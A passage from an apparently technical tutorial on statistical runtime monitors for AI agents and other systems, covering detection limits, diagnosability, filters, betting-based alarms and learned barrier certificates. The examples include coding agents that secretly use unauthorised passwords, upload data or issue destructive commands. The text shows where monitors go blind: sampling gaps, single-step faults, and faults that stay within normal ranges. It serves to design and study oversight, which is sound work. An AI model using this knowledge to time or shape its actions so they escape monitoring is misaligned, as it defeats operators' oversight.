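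Often only some faults are invisible to the monitor. Suppose 20% of faulty runs produce records with the same distribution as sound runs. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% raises the alarm on only 1% of those faulty runs, so it misses at least 0.20 × 0.99, or 19.8%, of all faults, even if it catches every visible one. An operator who wants a miss rate of 10% at the same false-alarm rate has to let the monitor see more of the agent's behaviour.

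The floor on error rates is set by the best possible monitor. Extra observations never raise it, because a monitor can always ignore them. But an actual classifier can fall further short of the best possible monitor when added text misleads it, and Anthropic's classifier did worse when it received more observations.

### How many steps the targets need

The total variation distance is awkward to calculate for a long record of commands and text. The KL divergence also limits the two error rates, and it is easier to work with because, when steps are independent, the divergence of the whole record is the sum of the divergences of its steps.

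To derive the limit, divide the faulty runs into those that trigger an alarm, a share of 1 − β, and those that don't, a share of β. Consider the inverse likelihood ratio, which is a record's probability in a sound run divided by its probability in a faulty one. Its mean over the faulty runs with an alarm is at most α/(1 − β). Since the mean of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the mean, the mean log likelihood ratio in these runs is at least log((1 − β)/α). The same argument gives at least log(β/(1 − α)) for the faulty runs without an alarm. Weighting the two by their shares gives

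KL(P₁‖P₀) ≥ (1 − β) log((1 − β)/α) + β log(β/(1 − α)).

For α = 1% and β = 10%, the right-hand side is 3.82. Each observed step of a faulty run contributes 0.140 on average, so by Wald's identity the monitor needs at least 27 steps on average. This matches the earlier estimate for Wald's test, but it is a lower limit for every monitor that meets the two targets exactly, whatever its stopping rule. A monitor that decides after a fixed number of steps would need about 55.

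If runs end after 12 steps, the whole record supplies only 12 × 0.140 = 1.68. With α = 1%, the inequality then implies that any monitor must miss at least about 49% of faults. This example is simple enough that we can work out the best possible monitor, which misses 69%. It always raises the alarm at four or more flags and does so at three flags a little under half the time. At the same false-alarm rate, the total variation floor rules out only miss rates below 38%. Both limits can therefore show that a pair of targets is out of reach, but not that it is achievable.

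The KL limit is also uninformative when faulty runs sometimes contain an event that never occurs in sound ones, because the divergence is then infinite. Suppose 30% of faulty runs contain a forbidden upload and the rest look sound. An upload proves that a run is faulty, but the total variation distance is only 0.3, and a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% still misses about 69% of faults.

### When the monitor sees only some of the steps

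Suppose the monitor receives a random third of the steps. The steps it misses do not change the likelihood ratio, so the average evidence falls to 0.047 per step and the average number of steps required rises from 27 to about 82. This slows detection, but the monitor can still meet both targets if the run is long enough.

When a monitor samples whole runs, longer runs do not reduce the minimum share of faults it misses. If it receives everything from a random third of runs and nothing from the others, the total variation distance between what it receives with and without a fault is at most one third. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it therefore misses at least about 66% of faults. The same limit applies when the monitor samples a third of individual steps and the fault leaves its only trace in one step, such as a single delete command. An operator therefore needs to know whether the faults that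 matter leave many traces or just one before deciding what share of activity to inspect.

### Whether a hidden fault must show itself

Engineers who monitor machines have long asked whether they can eventually detect a hidden fault from the events they can observe. In 1995 Meera Sampath and colleagues, whose examples included heating and ventilation equipment, made this question precise for discrete-event systems, which move between a finite number of states through distinct events. The monitor sees some events, but others, including the fault, are hidden. The system is diagnosable if there is a number n such that, within n events of any fault, the visible record could not have come from a fault-free run.

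In one example, a coding agent's sound runs alternate between two visible events, "edit" and "test". Before any edit, the agent may commit a hidden fault by picking up a password it has no permission to use. From then on it repeats "edit, test, upload". Sound runs never contain an upload, so the third visible event after the fault reveals it, which makes the system diagnosable.

In a variant of this system, after the fault, the agent may either upload at the end of each edit-and-test cycle or go straight back to editing. A faulty run can then repeat "edit, test" indefinitely, and the monitor cannot rule out that the run is sound. No fixed n works, so this variant is not diagnosable.

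The standard test builds a second automaton, called the diagnoser, which reads the visible events and lists every state the system could be in, each labelled normal or faulty. According to lecture notes by Klaus Schmidt, a fault is diagnosable if and only if the diagnoser has no indeterminate cycles. An indeterminate cycle is a loop in the diagnoser where both labels remain possible and which a single faulty run can follow forever.

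The second condition matters in the first version of the coding agent. While the monitor reads "edit, test, edit, test", it cannot rule out a fault, because one may have occurred just before the latest edit. But any given fault would have led to an upload by the end of its cycle, so the suspected fault is a new one in each cycle. In the second version, one old fault can explain the whole record. Building the diagnoser can take time exponential in the number of states, but Schmidt points to methods from 2001 and 2002 that answer the question in polynomial time without building one.

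The monitor may be able to use the timing of events as well as their order. *Detectability and Diagnosability of Discrete Event Systems* describes an extension to systems with continuous time, in which the diagnoser also uses the delays between events. If the password in our example made each test run noticeably slower, the delays could reveal a fault that is undetectable from the event names alone.

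A diagnoser that raises an alarm only when it is certain of a fault has a false-alarm rate of zero, and in a diagnosable system it catches every fault followed by at least n more events. Both guarantees require the designer to list everything a sound run can do. A language-model agent may issue almost any command for a legitimate reason, so few records would rule out a sound run.

David Thorsley and Demosthenis Teneketzis relaxed the requirement in 2005 by adding probabilities to the events. In one version of their definition, the chance that the monitor is still uncertain must shrink to zero as more events follow the fault. The second coding agent meets this definition if it uploads with a fixed probability in each cycle. If that probability is 10%, the chance of no upload after 22 cycles is 0.9²², or just under 10%.

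A weaker version requires only that the monitor become almost certain. The warning flag meets only this version, because every pattern of flags can also occur in a sound run and so no record proves a fault. In a faulty run, however, the likelihood ratio eventually exceeds any limit. Both versions are asymptotic guarantees, so neither limits how long the alarm can take.

### Keeping track of the probability of a fault

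A monitor can use partial observations well by tracking the probability that the agent is already faulty. The usual framework is a hidden Markov model, in which the monitor cannot see the system's state. The current state alone determines the probabilities of the next state and of each observation, and these probabilities are known. A filter updates the probability of each state after every observation.

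In the simplest case there are two states, sound and faulty. Suppose a sound agent turns faulty with probability 1% at each step and then stays faulty, and the monitor currently puts the probability of a fault at 10%. When a new warning flag arrives, the filter makes two calculations:

- It allows for a fault that has just begun. The probability rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109.
- It weighs the flag. A faulty agent that raises one has a joint probability of 0.109 × 0.20 = 0.0218, and a sound agent that raises one has 0.891 × 0.05 = 0.0446. The new probability of a fault is 0.0218/(0.0218 + 0.0446), or 33%.

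A quiet step would have lowered it to 9.3%. Two more flags in a row would raise it from 33% to 67% and then to 89%.

The natural stopping rule raises the alarm when this posterior probability reaches a threshold. Albert Shiryaev studied this rule in the 1960s, using a model in which the fault has the same chance of beginning at every step and observations are independent and identically distributed before the fault and again after it. Cooper and Meyn (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Stopping in POMDPs*, describe the rule as optimal in this model. If we divide the posterior odds by the per-step chance of a fault and let that chance shrink to zero, we get the statistic used in the Shiryaev–Roberts rule of the previous section.

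With a threshold of 99%, the chance that the fault has not yet begun when an alarm sounds is at most 1%, so at most 1% of alarms are false. This differs from guaranteeing that at most 1% of fault-free runs are interrupted, and it is more useful in one respect, because it already accounts for how common faults are.

It also depends on getting that frequency right. If faults begin at 0.01% of steps but the model assumes 1%, its odds of a fault are about 100 times too high. When it raises an alarm at 99%, the true probability of a fault is then only about 50%. The monitor cannot detect this mistake from the flags alone until it has seen many runs.

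### Why the filter needs a full model

Besides the frequency of faults, the filter needs the probability of every observation in every state and of every move between states. Two states are enough to model an artificial flag. For an agent that edits files and plans ahead, the probability of the next command depends on the task, the files and what the agent has tried so far. An accurate model of such an agent would need a vast number of states, and nobody has measured the probabilities for them.

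Some parts of the situation may have no sensible probabilities. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) gives the example of an aircraft about to land while a maintenance vehicle may cross the runway. The aircraft's sensor makes errors with known probabilities, but the designers don't want to guess how often the driver will choose to cross. Their monitor calculates the current risk by assuming the choices that make it highest. An AI agent's monitor has a similar problem with a user's replies.

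The filter must then keep one probability distribution for each way the choices could have gone, and the number of distributions can grow exponentially. Junges and colleagues avoid this by calculating the worst-case risk directly from the model and the observed record, which takes polynomial time. The monitor still needs the model but no longer needs probabilities for the driver's choices.

Cooper and Meyn try to do without the filter. They replace the posterior with the CUSUM statistic, which a monitor can calculate from a rough guess at the likelihood ratio, and use Q-learning on simulated runs to learn when to raise the alarm. For each value of the statistic, Q-learning estimates the expected penalty for raising the alarm now and for waiting. The monitor raises the alarm when the estimated penalty for waiting is at least as large. The penalty is 1 for each step of delay and a chosen amount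 κ for each step by which an alarm is too early.

In Cooper and Meyn's main test, the observations were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the fault raised the mean from 0 to 0.5. They built the CUSUM statistic from the correct likelihood ratio and from two incorrect ones. In all three cases, the learned rule's average cost was within 3% of that of CUSUM with its best threshold. When they changed the distribution of the fault's starting time, the learned rule did better than Shiryaev's, which was no longer optimal.

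However, learning a threshold does not make up for a poor statistic. With the incorrect likelihood ratios, even the best threshold gave clearly higher costs. For κ of 3 or more, the learned rule that used both incorrect statistics had a lower cost than either statistic with its own best threshold.

The method minimises an average cost, so it gives no bound on the rate of false alarms or misses. It also measures a false alarm by how far it precedes the fault, which assumes that every run eventually becomes faulty, but most runs of a working agent never do. The monitor no longer needs a full model while it runs, but the training described by Cooper and Meyn relies on a simulator that produces realistic faults at known times.

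### Monitors that learn what partial observations mean

In earlier work, *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021) trained neural networks to predict from incomplete, noisy observations whether a system would reach an unsafe state within a fixed time. They simulated six physical and biological systems and labelled each sequence with the outcome. One version of their monitor predicted the label directly from the observations, while another used one network to reconstruct the hidden states and a second to classify them.

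Reconstruction usually helped. For a pendulum balanced on a cart, the monitor saw only a noisy measure of energy, while the danger depended on the angle. The direct version was right 96.3% of the time and the two-step version 98.4%. For a helicopter model with 28 state variables, the monitor saw only the altitude, and the two-step version was right 99.8% of the time. That result is less surprising because "unsafe" meant a negative altitude, so the fault showed up in the one visible variable and hiding the others did little harm.

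Cairoli and colleagues used conformal prediction to add a guarantee. This method uses labelled examples kept out of training to measure how unusual a prediction is. The monitor gives a set of labels instead of one, and the set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, here 95%. In tests of the two-step version, the set contained the correct label 94.9% of the time for the pendulum and 96.6% of the time for a system of three water tanks.

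This guarantee covers all sequences together, so it can hide a high miss rate. If 3% of sequences lead to danger, a monitor that always outputs "safe" is right 97% of the time but misses every one that does. The guarantee also requires exchangeable data. Cairoli and colleagues note that a monitor in use receives overlapping windows from the same run, which are not exchangeable, although they found that coverage stayed close to 95% in practice.

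If a hidden Markov model is available, one can prove that a learned monitor handles every record correctly. Van der Maas and Junges (2025) aim to do this in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*. They define the risk of a record as the probability that the system is in a dangerous state, given the observations. A monitor is correct if it raises the alarm on every record whose risk is above a chosen threshold and on none whose risk is below it.

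Their introductory example is a car whose sensor reads "dry" on a dry road and "icy" both on an icy road and when the car has slid off it. The probability that the car is off the road is 10% after "dry, icy" and 13/22, or about 59%, after "dry, icy, icy". With a threshold of 25% and records of up to three readings, a correct monitor raises the alarm after two icy readings in a row.

A monitor that is correct in this sense can still have high error rates. The probabilities in the example imply that 32.5% of cars are off the road by the third reading. The monitor raises the alarm for all of them, but also for a third of the cars still on the road, because their readings are identical to those of cars that have left it. The proof shows that the monitor's alarms follow correctly from its readings, but no proof can remove the errors that occur because the sensor cannot distinguish ice from a ditch.

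To find such monitors, van der Maas and Junges use a learning algorithm that proposes a small automaton. They then search for a record that the automaton classifies wrongly and feed it back to the algorithm, repeating this until the search finds none. The search covers all possible records up to a fixed length, as many as 10²² in one benchmark. When they instead checked only up to 100,000 sampled records, 6 of 38 learned monitors missed alarms that the model required. None of the 38 gave false alarms as they define them.

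The time needed for exhaustive checking grows quickly with the length of the record. The problem is coNP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. For a version of the car with three states, checking for false alarms took less than a second with records of 10 readings and about 21 minutes with records of 25. Van der Maas and Junges leave very long records to future work, but an agent's run may have hundreds of steps.

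### Choosing what to look at

So far we have treated what the monitor sees as fixed, but an operator can often choose it, for example by reading only command names or by paying for a stronger model to examine the agent's full reasoning. In *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model*, Lubenia and Banerjee (2026) study a monitor that can perform one of several experiments, or none, at each step, with a limit on how often it may use each experiment before a fault begins.

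Their rule resembles CUSUM, except that its running total can fall below zero. The monitor uses the most informative experiment while the total is zero or above. When the total falls below zero, a sign that nothing has changed, it switches to less informative experiments and then to none. After a limited number of steps it returns to the most informative one. As with CUSUM, a threshold of log γ keeps the average run length to false alarm at γ or more, however the operator adjusts the switching.

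The monitor has only a range of possibilities for how a fault will look under each experiment, so it ranks the experiments by how informative each would be in its worst case. In Lubenia and Banerjee's example, a fault raises the mean of the third experiment's readings by at least 1 and that of the first by at least 0.5. The third therefore ranks highest, even though the actual increase is 2 for the third and 2.5 for the first.

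In a simulated run with a fault at step 50, the rule used the third experiment six times before the fault, while a monitor that used only that experiment ran it 49 times, and their delays were similar. Lubenia and Banerjee prove that in the worst case the two delays differ by at most a constant that doesn't grow with γ. For large γ, the earlier formula for the smallest delay applies to both, using the best experiment's worst-case KL divergence. With γ = 1,000 and a divergence of 0.5, the formula gives a delay of about 14 steps.

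Random sampling of a third of the steps, by contrast, triples the delay. The adaptive rule avoids most of that added delay because it skips steps mainly when the record seems sound and increases scrutiny once suspicion rises. The proof requires independent observations and a fault that persists until the monitor finds it. In the simulated example, the settings left about 45% of the steps before a fault without any experiment. A fault consisting of a single command at a random moment would fall into one of those gaps about 45% of the time, and no threshold would catch it there.

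## Alarms that stay valid at every step against an uncertain model

The tests and filters described so far need exact probabilities for normal behaviour, which nobody has for an AI agent. A designer may still be able to give a range. In the warning-flag example, past runs might suggest that a normal step raises a flag with a probability between 3% and 7%, depending on the task. Using a method statisticians call testing by betting, a monitor can guarantee a false-alarm rate across the whole range, for runs of any length.

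### Testing by betting

The monitor keeps a number called its wealth, which starts at 1. Before each step it sets a payoff for every observation that could come next, then multiplies its wealth by the payoff for the observation that arrives. Payoffs cannot be negative, and their mean must be at most 1 under every distribution that the designer considers possible for normal behaviour. A set of payoffs that meets both conditions is called a fair bet. The monitor raises the alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α, which is 100 for a false-alarm rate of 1%.

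If normal steps raise a flag exactly 5% of the time, the likelihood ratios from the earlier example, 4 for a flag and 0.84 for a quiet step, have a mean of 1 and so form a fair bet. The one-sided version of Wald's test is therefore a betting monitor. If the normal rate could be as high as 7%, the mean could be 0.07 × 4 + 0.93 × 0.84 = 1.06, and the bet would no longer be fair. The monitor can instead compare the faulty rate of 20% with 7%, the closest normal rate. A flag then multiplies the monitor's wealth by 0.20/0.07 = 2.86, and a quiet step multiplies it by 0.80/0.93 = 0.86. In a faulty run, the logarithm of wealth grows on average by 0.090 per step instead of 0.140, and the mean wait for an alarm rises from about 33 steps to about 51.

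The bound on false alarms follows from an inequality that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. Suppose the run is normal, and freeze the wealth as soon as it reaches 1/α. Whatever has happened so far, the next bet multiplies wealth by at most 1 on average, so mean wealth never exceeds its starting value of 1. Let p be the probability of an alarm within the first n steps. Runs with an alarm have a frozen wealth of at least 1/α, and all other runs have at least 0. Therefore

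p × (1/α) ≤ 1, so p ≤ α.

The bound is the same for every n, so it covers a run of any length.

This proof requires only that each bet be fair given everything observed before it, so the steps don't have to be independent. The agent that reissues a failed delete command is again a useful example. A payoff of 10 for a destructive command is fair while normal agents issue one at 1% of steps. But if normal agents repeat a failed delete 60% of the time, the same payoff has a mean of at least 6 right after a failure, so the payoff at that step must be much smaller. The designer therefore has to know roughly how earlier steps change the probabilities of later ones.

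### Test martingales and e-processes

The wealth from a series of fair bets is a test supermartingale. It starts at 1, is never negative, and has an expected next value, given the past, that is never above its current value under any model the designer considers possible. If the expected next value always equals the current value, the wealth is a test martingale. The likelihood ratio is a test martingale when the distribution of normal behaviour is known exactly.

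An e-process only has to have a mean of at most 1 whenever the monitor stops, so it may rise on average at some steps. For each possible model, some test supermartingale is always at least as large as the e-process, and it can differ between models. Ville's inequality says that, under its model, each of these supermartingales has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α. An alarm raised when the e-process reaches 1/α therefore still has a false-alarm rate of at most α.

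E-processes are useful when the designer knows something about the run as a whole. Suppose flags in a normal run are independent and equally likely at every step, with a probability that could be anything from 0 to 1. A fair bet on each step must have a mean payoff of at most 1 even when that probability is 0 or 1, so the payoff can't exceed 1 after either a flag or a quiet step, and wealth can never grow. But a record that alternates between flags and quiet steps for 20 steps is clearly suspicious, because its probability is at most about one in a million under any constant flag probability.

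An e-process can detect this pattern. It divides the probability of the record under a theory of alternation by the highest probability that any constant rate gives it. If the theory gives each outcome a 50% probability at the first step and each later switch a 90% probability, the e-process reaches about 71,000 after 20 steps.

### Models that give a range for the next observation

Kurečka and colleagues study robust models, which assign to every history a set of possible distributions for the next observation. A run is consistent with the model if the true distribution always lies in the set for the current history. The true distribution may be a different member of the set at every step and may depend on the entire past.

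These methods use a set of models because a single model learned from finite data is almost certainly slightly wrong. An alarm indicating that the model is wrong would be correct, but the operator would learn nothing new from it. A set wide enough to cover the estimation error avoids such alarms, but the monitor then can't detect faults that stay within the set.

If the monitor sees only part of the agent's behaviour, the designer predicts the next partial observation instead of the next full state. The theory requires a finite number of possible observations, so a monitor for a coding agent could predict the type of the next tool call more easily than its full text. The designer does not need to model the hidden states, but hidden differences between runs can widen the range of probabilities that the model must allow. Suppose normal agents issue destructive commands at 1% of steps in ordinary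 tasks and at 30% in clean-up tasks, and the monitor cannot tell which kind of task it is watching. The range must then run from 1% to 30%, so a faulty agent that issues them at 10% of steps in an ordinary task is consistent with the model.

Kurečka and colleagues prove that betting monitors are complete for robust models whose sets are convex polytopes, such as those given by a lower and an upper probability for each outcome. This means that for every monitor with a false-alarm rate of at most α, some betting monitor has the same guarantee and raises its first alarm at least as early on every record the model allows. A designer therefore never needs a more general e-process.

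The proof relies on being able to switch from one allowed distribution to another at any step. A model with an unknown but constant flag rate does not allow this, which is why the alternating flags required an e-process. The theorem shows that a good betting monitor exists, but not which bets it places.

### A worked example with wind

Kurečka and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves left or right along a line of cells. According to the model, it moves in the intended direction with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise slips the opposite way. In reality, a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed with probability 0.95 and moves to the left with probability 0.55, both outside the model's range.

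Suppose the agent always moves right, and the monitor pays 1.1 for a success and 0.4 for a slip. The mean payoff is highest when the success probability is 0.85, where it is

0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995,

so the bet is fair. In the wind, the mean growth of log wealth per step is

0.95 × ln 1.1 + 0.05 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.045.

For a false-alarm rate of 5%, wealth must reach 20, whose logarithm is 3.0. This takes roughly 3.0/0.045, or 67 steps.

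The best bet here pays 0.95/0.85 = 1.12 for a success and 0.05/0.15 = 0.33 for a slip. It gains 0.051 per step and takes about 59 steps. A bet with a higher mean payoff is not necessarily better. Paying 1/0.85 = 1.18 for a success and nothing for a slip is also fair, and its mean payoff in the wind is 1.12, compared with 1.07 for the bet of 1.1 and 0.4. But a single slip wipes out the monitor's wealth permanently. The monitor therefore raises an alarm only if the first 19 moves all succeed, which happens in 38% of windy runs.

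Even in windy runs that last the estimated 67 steps, the monitor raises an alarm only about 65% of the time. This figure comes from adding up the probabilities of all the sequences that lead to an alarm. With payoffs of 1.1 for a success and 0.4 for a slip, each slip cancels the gains from almost ten successes.

### How the monitor chooses its bets

The monitor in this example can place good bets because the designer knows about the wind. In general, the monitor has to learn during the run how the agent's behaviour differs from the model. Kurečka and colleagues separate this learning from the guarantee. A learning rule, which can be as complex as a neural network, assigns a weight to each possible next observation. A fixed procedure then turns the weights into a fair bet, so the false-alarm bound holds however poor the weights are.

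They compare two such procedures. The scale construction divides all the weights by the largest mean they could have under the model. The other procedure, which uses the reverse information projection, rescales the weights into a probability distribution q, a guess at the agent's true behaviour. It then finds the allowed distribution p closest to q in KL divergence and sets the payoff to q/p. In the wind example, a guess of 0.95 has 0.85 as its closest allowed value, which gives the best bet above. If the guess lies inside the range, then p equals q, the payoff is 1 for every observation, and the monitor loses nothing at that step.

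The speed of learning depends mainly on the features, the information about the history that the bets can use. Kurečka and colleagues tested several sets of features at a false-alarm rate of 5%, on a windy line of 13 cells where the agent tried to go left 90% of the time. The table gives the approximate mean number of steps to an alarm.

| Information used for betting | With the best fixed setting | When the monitor learns the setting |
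|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge of the wind, for comparison | 130 | – |
| Position of the current and next cell, and the model's prediction | 175 | 350 |
| How well each outcome matches the model's prediction | 650 | 1,200 |
| Separate estimates for every cell and direction | – | 2,100 |

A monitor that estimates each cell separately could eventually place the best bets, but it has to estimate the same wind again in every cell. A monitor that uses positions can combine the evidence from all the cells.

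To learn the settings, Kurečka and colleagues average the wealth of 300 betting rules with randomly drawn settings. An average of fair bets is fair, and the rules that do well come to make up most of the average. The average is always at least 1/300 of the best rule's wealth, so the monitor trails that rule by at most ln 300, or 5.7, in log wealth. At a gain of 0.05 per step, this could delay an alarm by up to 114 steps. The method is asymptotically optimal in the sense that this delay becomes negligible relative to the length of the test when a very strict false-alarm rate makes the test long. In a run of 120 steps, however, a 114-step delay would take up almost the entire run.

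Kurečka and colleagues tested 925 cases in 23 simulated environments, running each case 300 times for 10,000 steps. Eighteen environments came from standard test models, such as communication protocols, which they altered in nine ways. The other five were windy grids. The true behaviour was consistent with the model in 148 cases, and the false-alarm rate stayed below the 5% limit in each of them.

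The averaging method missed 5.0% of the mismatched runs in which an idealised monitor that used the true probabilities raised an alarm. The monitor with separate estimates missed 21.5% of these runs, and one based on prediction scores missed 15.8%. These figures exclude mismatched runs in which even the idealised monitor raised no alarm. On the windy grids, giving the averaging method the agent's coordinates almost doubled the number of runs it detected. The runs were far longer than most agent tasks, which gave the monitors much more time to gather evidence.

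### Alignment monitoring and its blind spot

The scores in that comparison come from *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025), where "alignment" means agreement between a model's predictions and the real system. At each step, the monitor predicts the next state, observes it, and scores the prediction. It can use the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened. The score is 0 for a perfect prediction and 2 for the worst.

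The monitor estimates the model's average expected score under the system's true probabilities, which it cannot see. It averages the observed scores and puts an interval around the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the interval contains the true average at every step, however long the run. The guarantee requires a bounded score and a next-state distribution that is fixed before the prediction, but steps can depend on each other. The monitor takes roughly 260 microseconds per step with a million possible states. However, Henzinger and colleagues assume that it can observe the full state.

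The interval only estimates how well the model predicts, but an operator could raise an alarm when the interval excludes the average that a correct model would produce. Henzinger and colleagues also describe a version that shows whether a new model predicts better or worse than one the operator already trusts.

An average score can look normal even when every prediction is wrong. Kurečka and colleagues show this with the windy line when the agent goes left and right equally often. The model predicts that a move succeeds with probability 0.75, so a success has a Brier score of 0.125 and a slip 1.125. If the model were right, the mean score would be 0.375. In the wind, the mean is 0.175 for moves to the right and 0.575 for moves to the left. These also average 0.375, so a monitor that checks only the overall mean could run forever without detecting a difference.

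Henzinger and colleagues offer a version that gives some predictions more weight. Giving more weight to moves in one direction would reveal the wind, but the designer would have to suspect that direction matters. A betting monitor with access to the agent's position can learn this from the data. If a monitor saw only whether each move succeeded, no method could detect the wind, because successes would occur independently 75% of the time, as the model predicts.

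Even when the errors do not cancel out, the interval can take many steps to become narrow enough. For an agent that always moves right, the formula of Henzinger and colleagues with δ = 5% needs roughly 165 steps to exclude 0.375, while the fixed bet of 1.1 and 0.4 needs about 67.

### Monitoring learned barrier certificates on robots

A safety argument often depends on only one property of the system, so a designer may not need to predict every observation. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a non-negative number to each state. B must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its mean must not rise from one step to the next. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the starting value of B. A robot that starts where B is 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of becoming unsafe.

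Engineers often train B as a neural network, which may fail the condition on its mean, especially if the robot or its surroundings change after training. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test this condition during operation. After each step, their monitor multiplies its wealth by

1 + λ × (new B − old B),

where it chooses λ before seeing the new state. If B rises from 0.10 to 0.13 and λ is 5, wealth grows by 15%. While the certificate is valid, B does not rise on average, so the bet is fair. The monitor keeps λ at or below 1/B so that wealth never becomes negative. It bets more when B has been rising recently and stops betting when B has been falling.

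A simpler rule, which also guarantees the false-alarm rate, is to raise an alarm when B reaches 1/α times its starting value. Cao and colleagues tested this rule and the adaptive bets with α = 5%, using 1,000 starting states of a simulated oscillator whose certificate became invalid at step 100. The alarm rate exceeded 5% for 82% of the starting states with the adaptive bets and for 18% with the simpler rule. In a different system with a valid certificate, the adaptive monitor's highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%.

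Cao and colleagues ran their robot experiments on a simulated arm controlled by π0.5, a pre-trained model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or place a wine bottle on a rack. They rotated its movement commands by various angles or pushed its hand with a constant force, producing 180 faulty runs of up to 300 steps. A run was unsafe if the arm left a set workspace. When the monitor raised an alarm, the arm stopped.

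Without the monitor, the arm left the workspace in 83 of the 180 runs, or 46%. The table shows the results for three alarm thresholds, all based on α = 10%. The bounds on false alarms follow from the paper's theorem.

| Alarm threshold | Bound on false alarms per run | Faulty runs with an alarm | Faulty runs that became unsafe despite the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower early in the run | 27% | 76% | 11% |
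| Constant | 10% | 73% | 22% |
| Higher early in the run | 10% | 35% | 36% |

The best safety result came with a guarantee only that the false-alarm rate would not exceed 27%. Cao and colleagues prove that if the threshold is below 1/α at any step, it cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate of α for every possible wealth process. None of the 30 runs without a fault triggered an alarm, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be close to 10%.

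In some runs, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up. Stopping the arm also did not help it complete the task. With the lower early threshold, it completed the task in 10 of the 180 faulty runs, compared with 12 without the monitor.

The guarantee limits alarms raised while the certificate is valid, but an operator may define false alarms differently. In the disturbed oscillator, the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of a million runs, but none of them became unsafe. The alarms correctly indicated that the certificate no longer held, but an operator who defined a fault as reaching an unsafe state would count them all as false. A monitor for an AI agent would have the same problem if unfamiliar but harmless tasks fell outside its model of normal behaviour. The robot monitor also had access to 134 coordinates of the simulated state, and Cao and colleagues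 leave partially observed systems to future work.

### Evidence for faults that begin late

A betting monitor handles late faults as badly as Wald's test, because its wealth shrinks during normal steps. Suppose the agent on the line always moves right and the air is calm for the first 100 steps, with a true success probability of 0.75. With payoffs of 1.1 and 0.4, log wealth falls by about 0.158 per step, to around −15.8. If the wind starts then, the monitor takes about 350 steps to recover its initial wealth and about 70 more to raise an alarm.

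One remedy is to divide the initial wealth among accounts that start betting at different times. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) uses such accounts to monitor a broad class of certificates that includes barriers. In the paper's example, a robot moves towards a target in steps of 0.01 and slips backwards a quarter of the time. It starts at distance 10, and an unexpected slope between distances 7 and 3 makes slips more likely. The robot takes about 600 steps to reach the slope, and until then every step is consistent with the certificate.

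The alarm depends on the total wealth in all accounts, so Ville's inequality still limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Giacobbe and colleagues state that the probability that the monitor raises an alarm before the certificate's condition has ever failed is at most δ. The bound includes false alarms in runs that become faulty later.

Dividing the wealth makes each account slower to trigger an alarm. If a run has 120 steps and an equal share starts betting at each step, a single account must multiply its share by 12,000 to reach a total of 100. The CUSUM rule needed the same factor for a false-alarm rate of 1% over 120 steps.

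If the run has no fixed end, the monitor can instead add new wealth. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) develops a general theory of such methods. An e-detector starts a new account with a wealth of 1 at every step and tracks either the sum of all accounts or the largest one. It raises the alarm when this number reaches γ. If all accounts place the same bets, the sum follows the Shiryaev–Roberts rule with the payoff in place of the likelihood ratio, and tracking the largest account gives a version of CUSUM. Any fair bet works, so e-detectors can handle uncertain models and dependent steps. Kurečka and colleagues point out that turning an existing betting monitor into an e-detector takes little extra work.

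As with the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, the average run length to false alarm is at least γ. But because new wealth is constantly added, Ville's inequality no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. For runs of at most 120 steps, a threshold of 12,000 again limits the false-alarm rate to 1%.

In the example where the wind starts after 100 calm steps, an e-detector with this threshold needs about (ln 12,000)/0.045, or 210, steps to detect it. That is half as many as the monitor that started with all its wealth needs, but still more than a typical run contains.

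If the designer does not know what the fault will look like, the monitor can average several e-detectors, each with bets suited to a different fault. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review of such methods, notes that the average is still an e-detector and has the same guarantee on the average run length. The number of e-detectors needed depends on the alarm threshold and how far faulty behaviour is from normal. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo also give explicit upper limits on the worst average delay at finite thresholds, but these limits depend on how the data behave after the fault begins.

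### What fair bets leave open about missed faults

The rules for fair betting limit only false alarms. The miss rate depends on how the faulty agent's behaviour differs from the model. For example, a monitor whose every bet returns exactly its stake follows the rules and never raises a false alarm, but it never detects a fault either.

If the faulty behaviour lies within the range for normal behaviour, the guarantee itself prevents detection. Suppose the normal range for the flag rate is 3% to 7%, and a fault raises flags at 6% of steps. The guarantee allows the monitor to raise an alarm in at most 1% of runs consistent with the range, which include these faulty runs. The monitor therefore misses at least 99% of them, whatever its bets and however long it watches.

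To guarantee a miss rate, the designer also has to describe faulty behaviour. Suppose every step of a faulty run has at least a 20% chance of raising a flag, whatever happened before. With payoffs of 2.86 and 0.86, a run of 120 steps with at least 19 flags ends with a wealth above 100, so the monitor must have raised an alarm by then. The chance that a faulty run contains fewer than 19 flags is at most about 10%. The monitor is therefore guaranteed a false-alarm rate of at most 1% and, for faults present from the start, a miss rate of at most about 10%. Neither guarantee requires independent steps or exact probabilities.

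But both depend on the gap between 7% and 20%. If faulty steps raised flags only 10% of the time, the same monitor would miss most faults. To measure this gap for a real agent, a designer needs runs labelled sound or faulty. The designer can also use labelled runs to set the bets, as in a method called E-valuator, which estimates the likelihood ratios from them.

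## Bounding false alarms with a threshold set on labelled runs

A betting monitor needs a range of probabilities for normal behaviour, which is hard to specify for an agent that can issue almost any command. Operators can limit false alarms without modelling the agent if they have a few hundred finished runs that people have labelled, along with scores from a verifier model. The verifier can be a black box, because the method uses only its scores.

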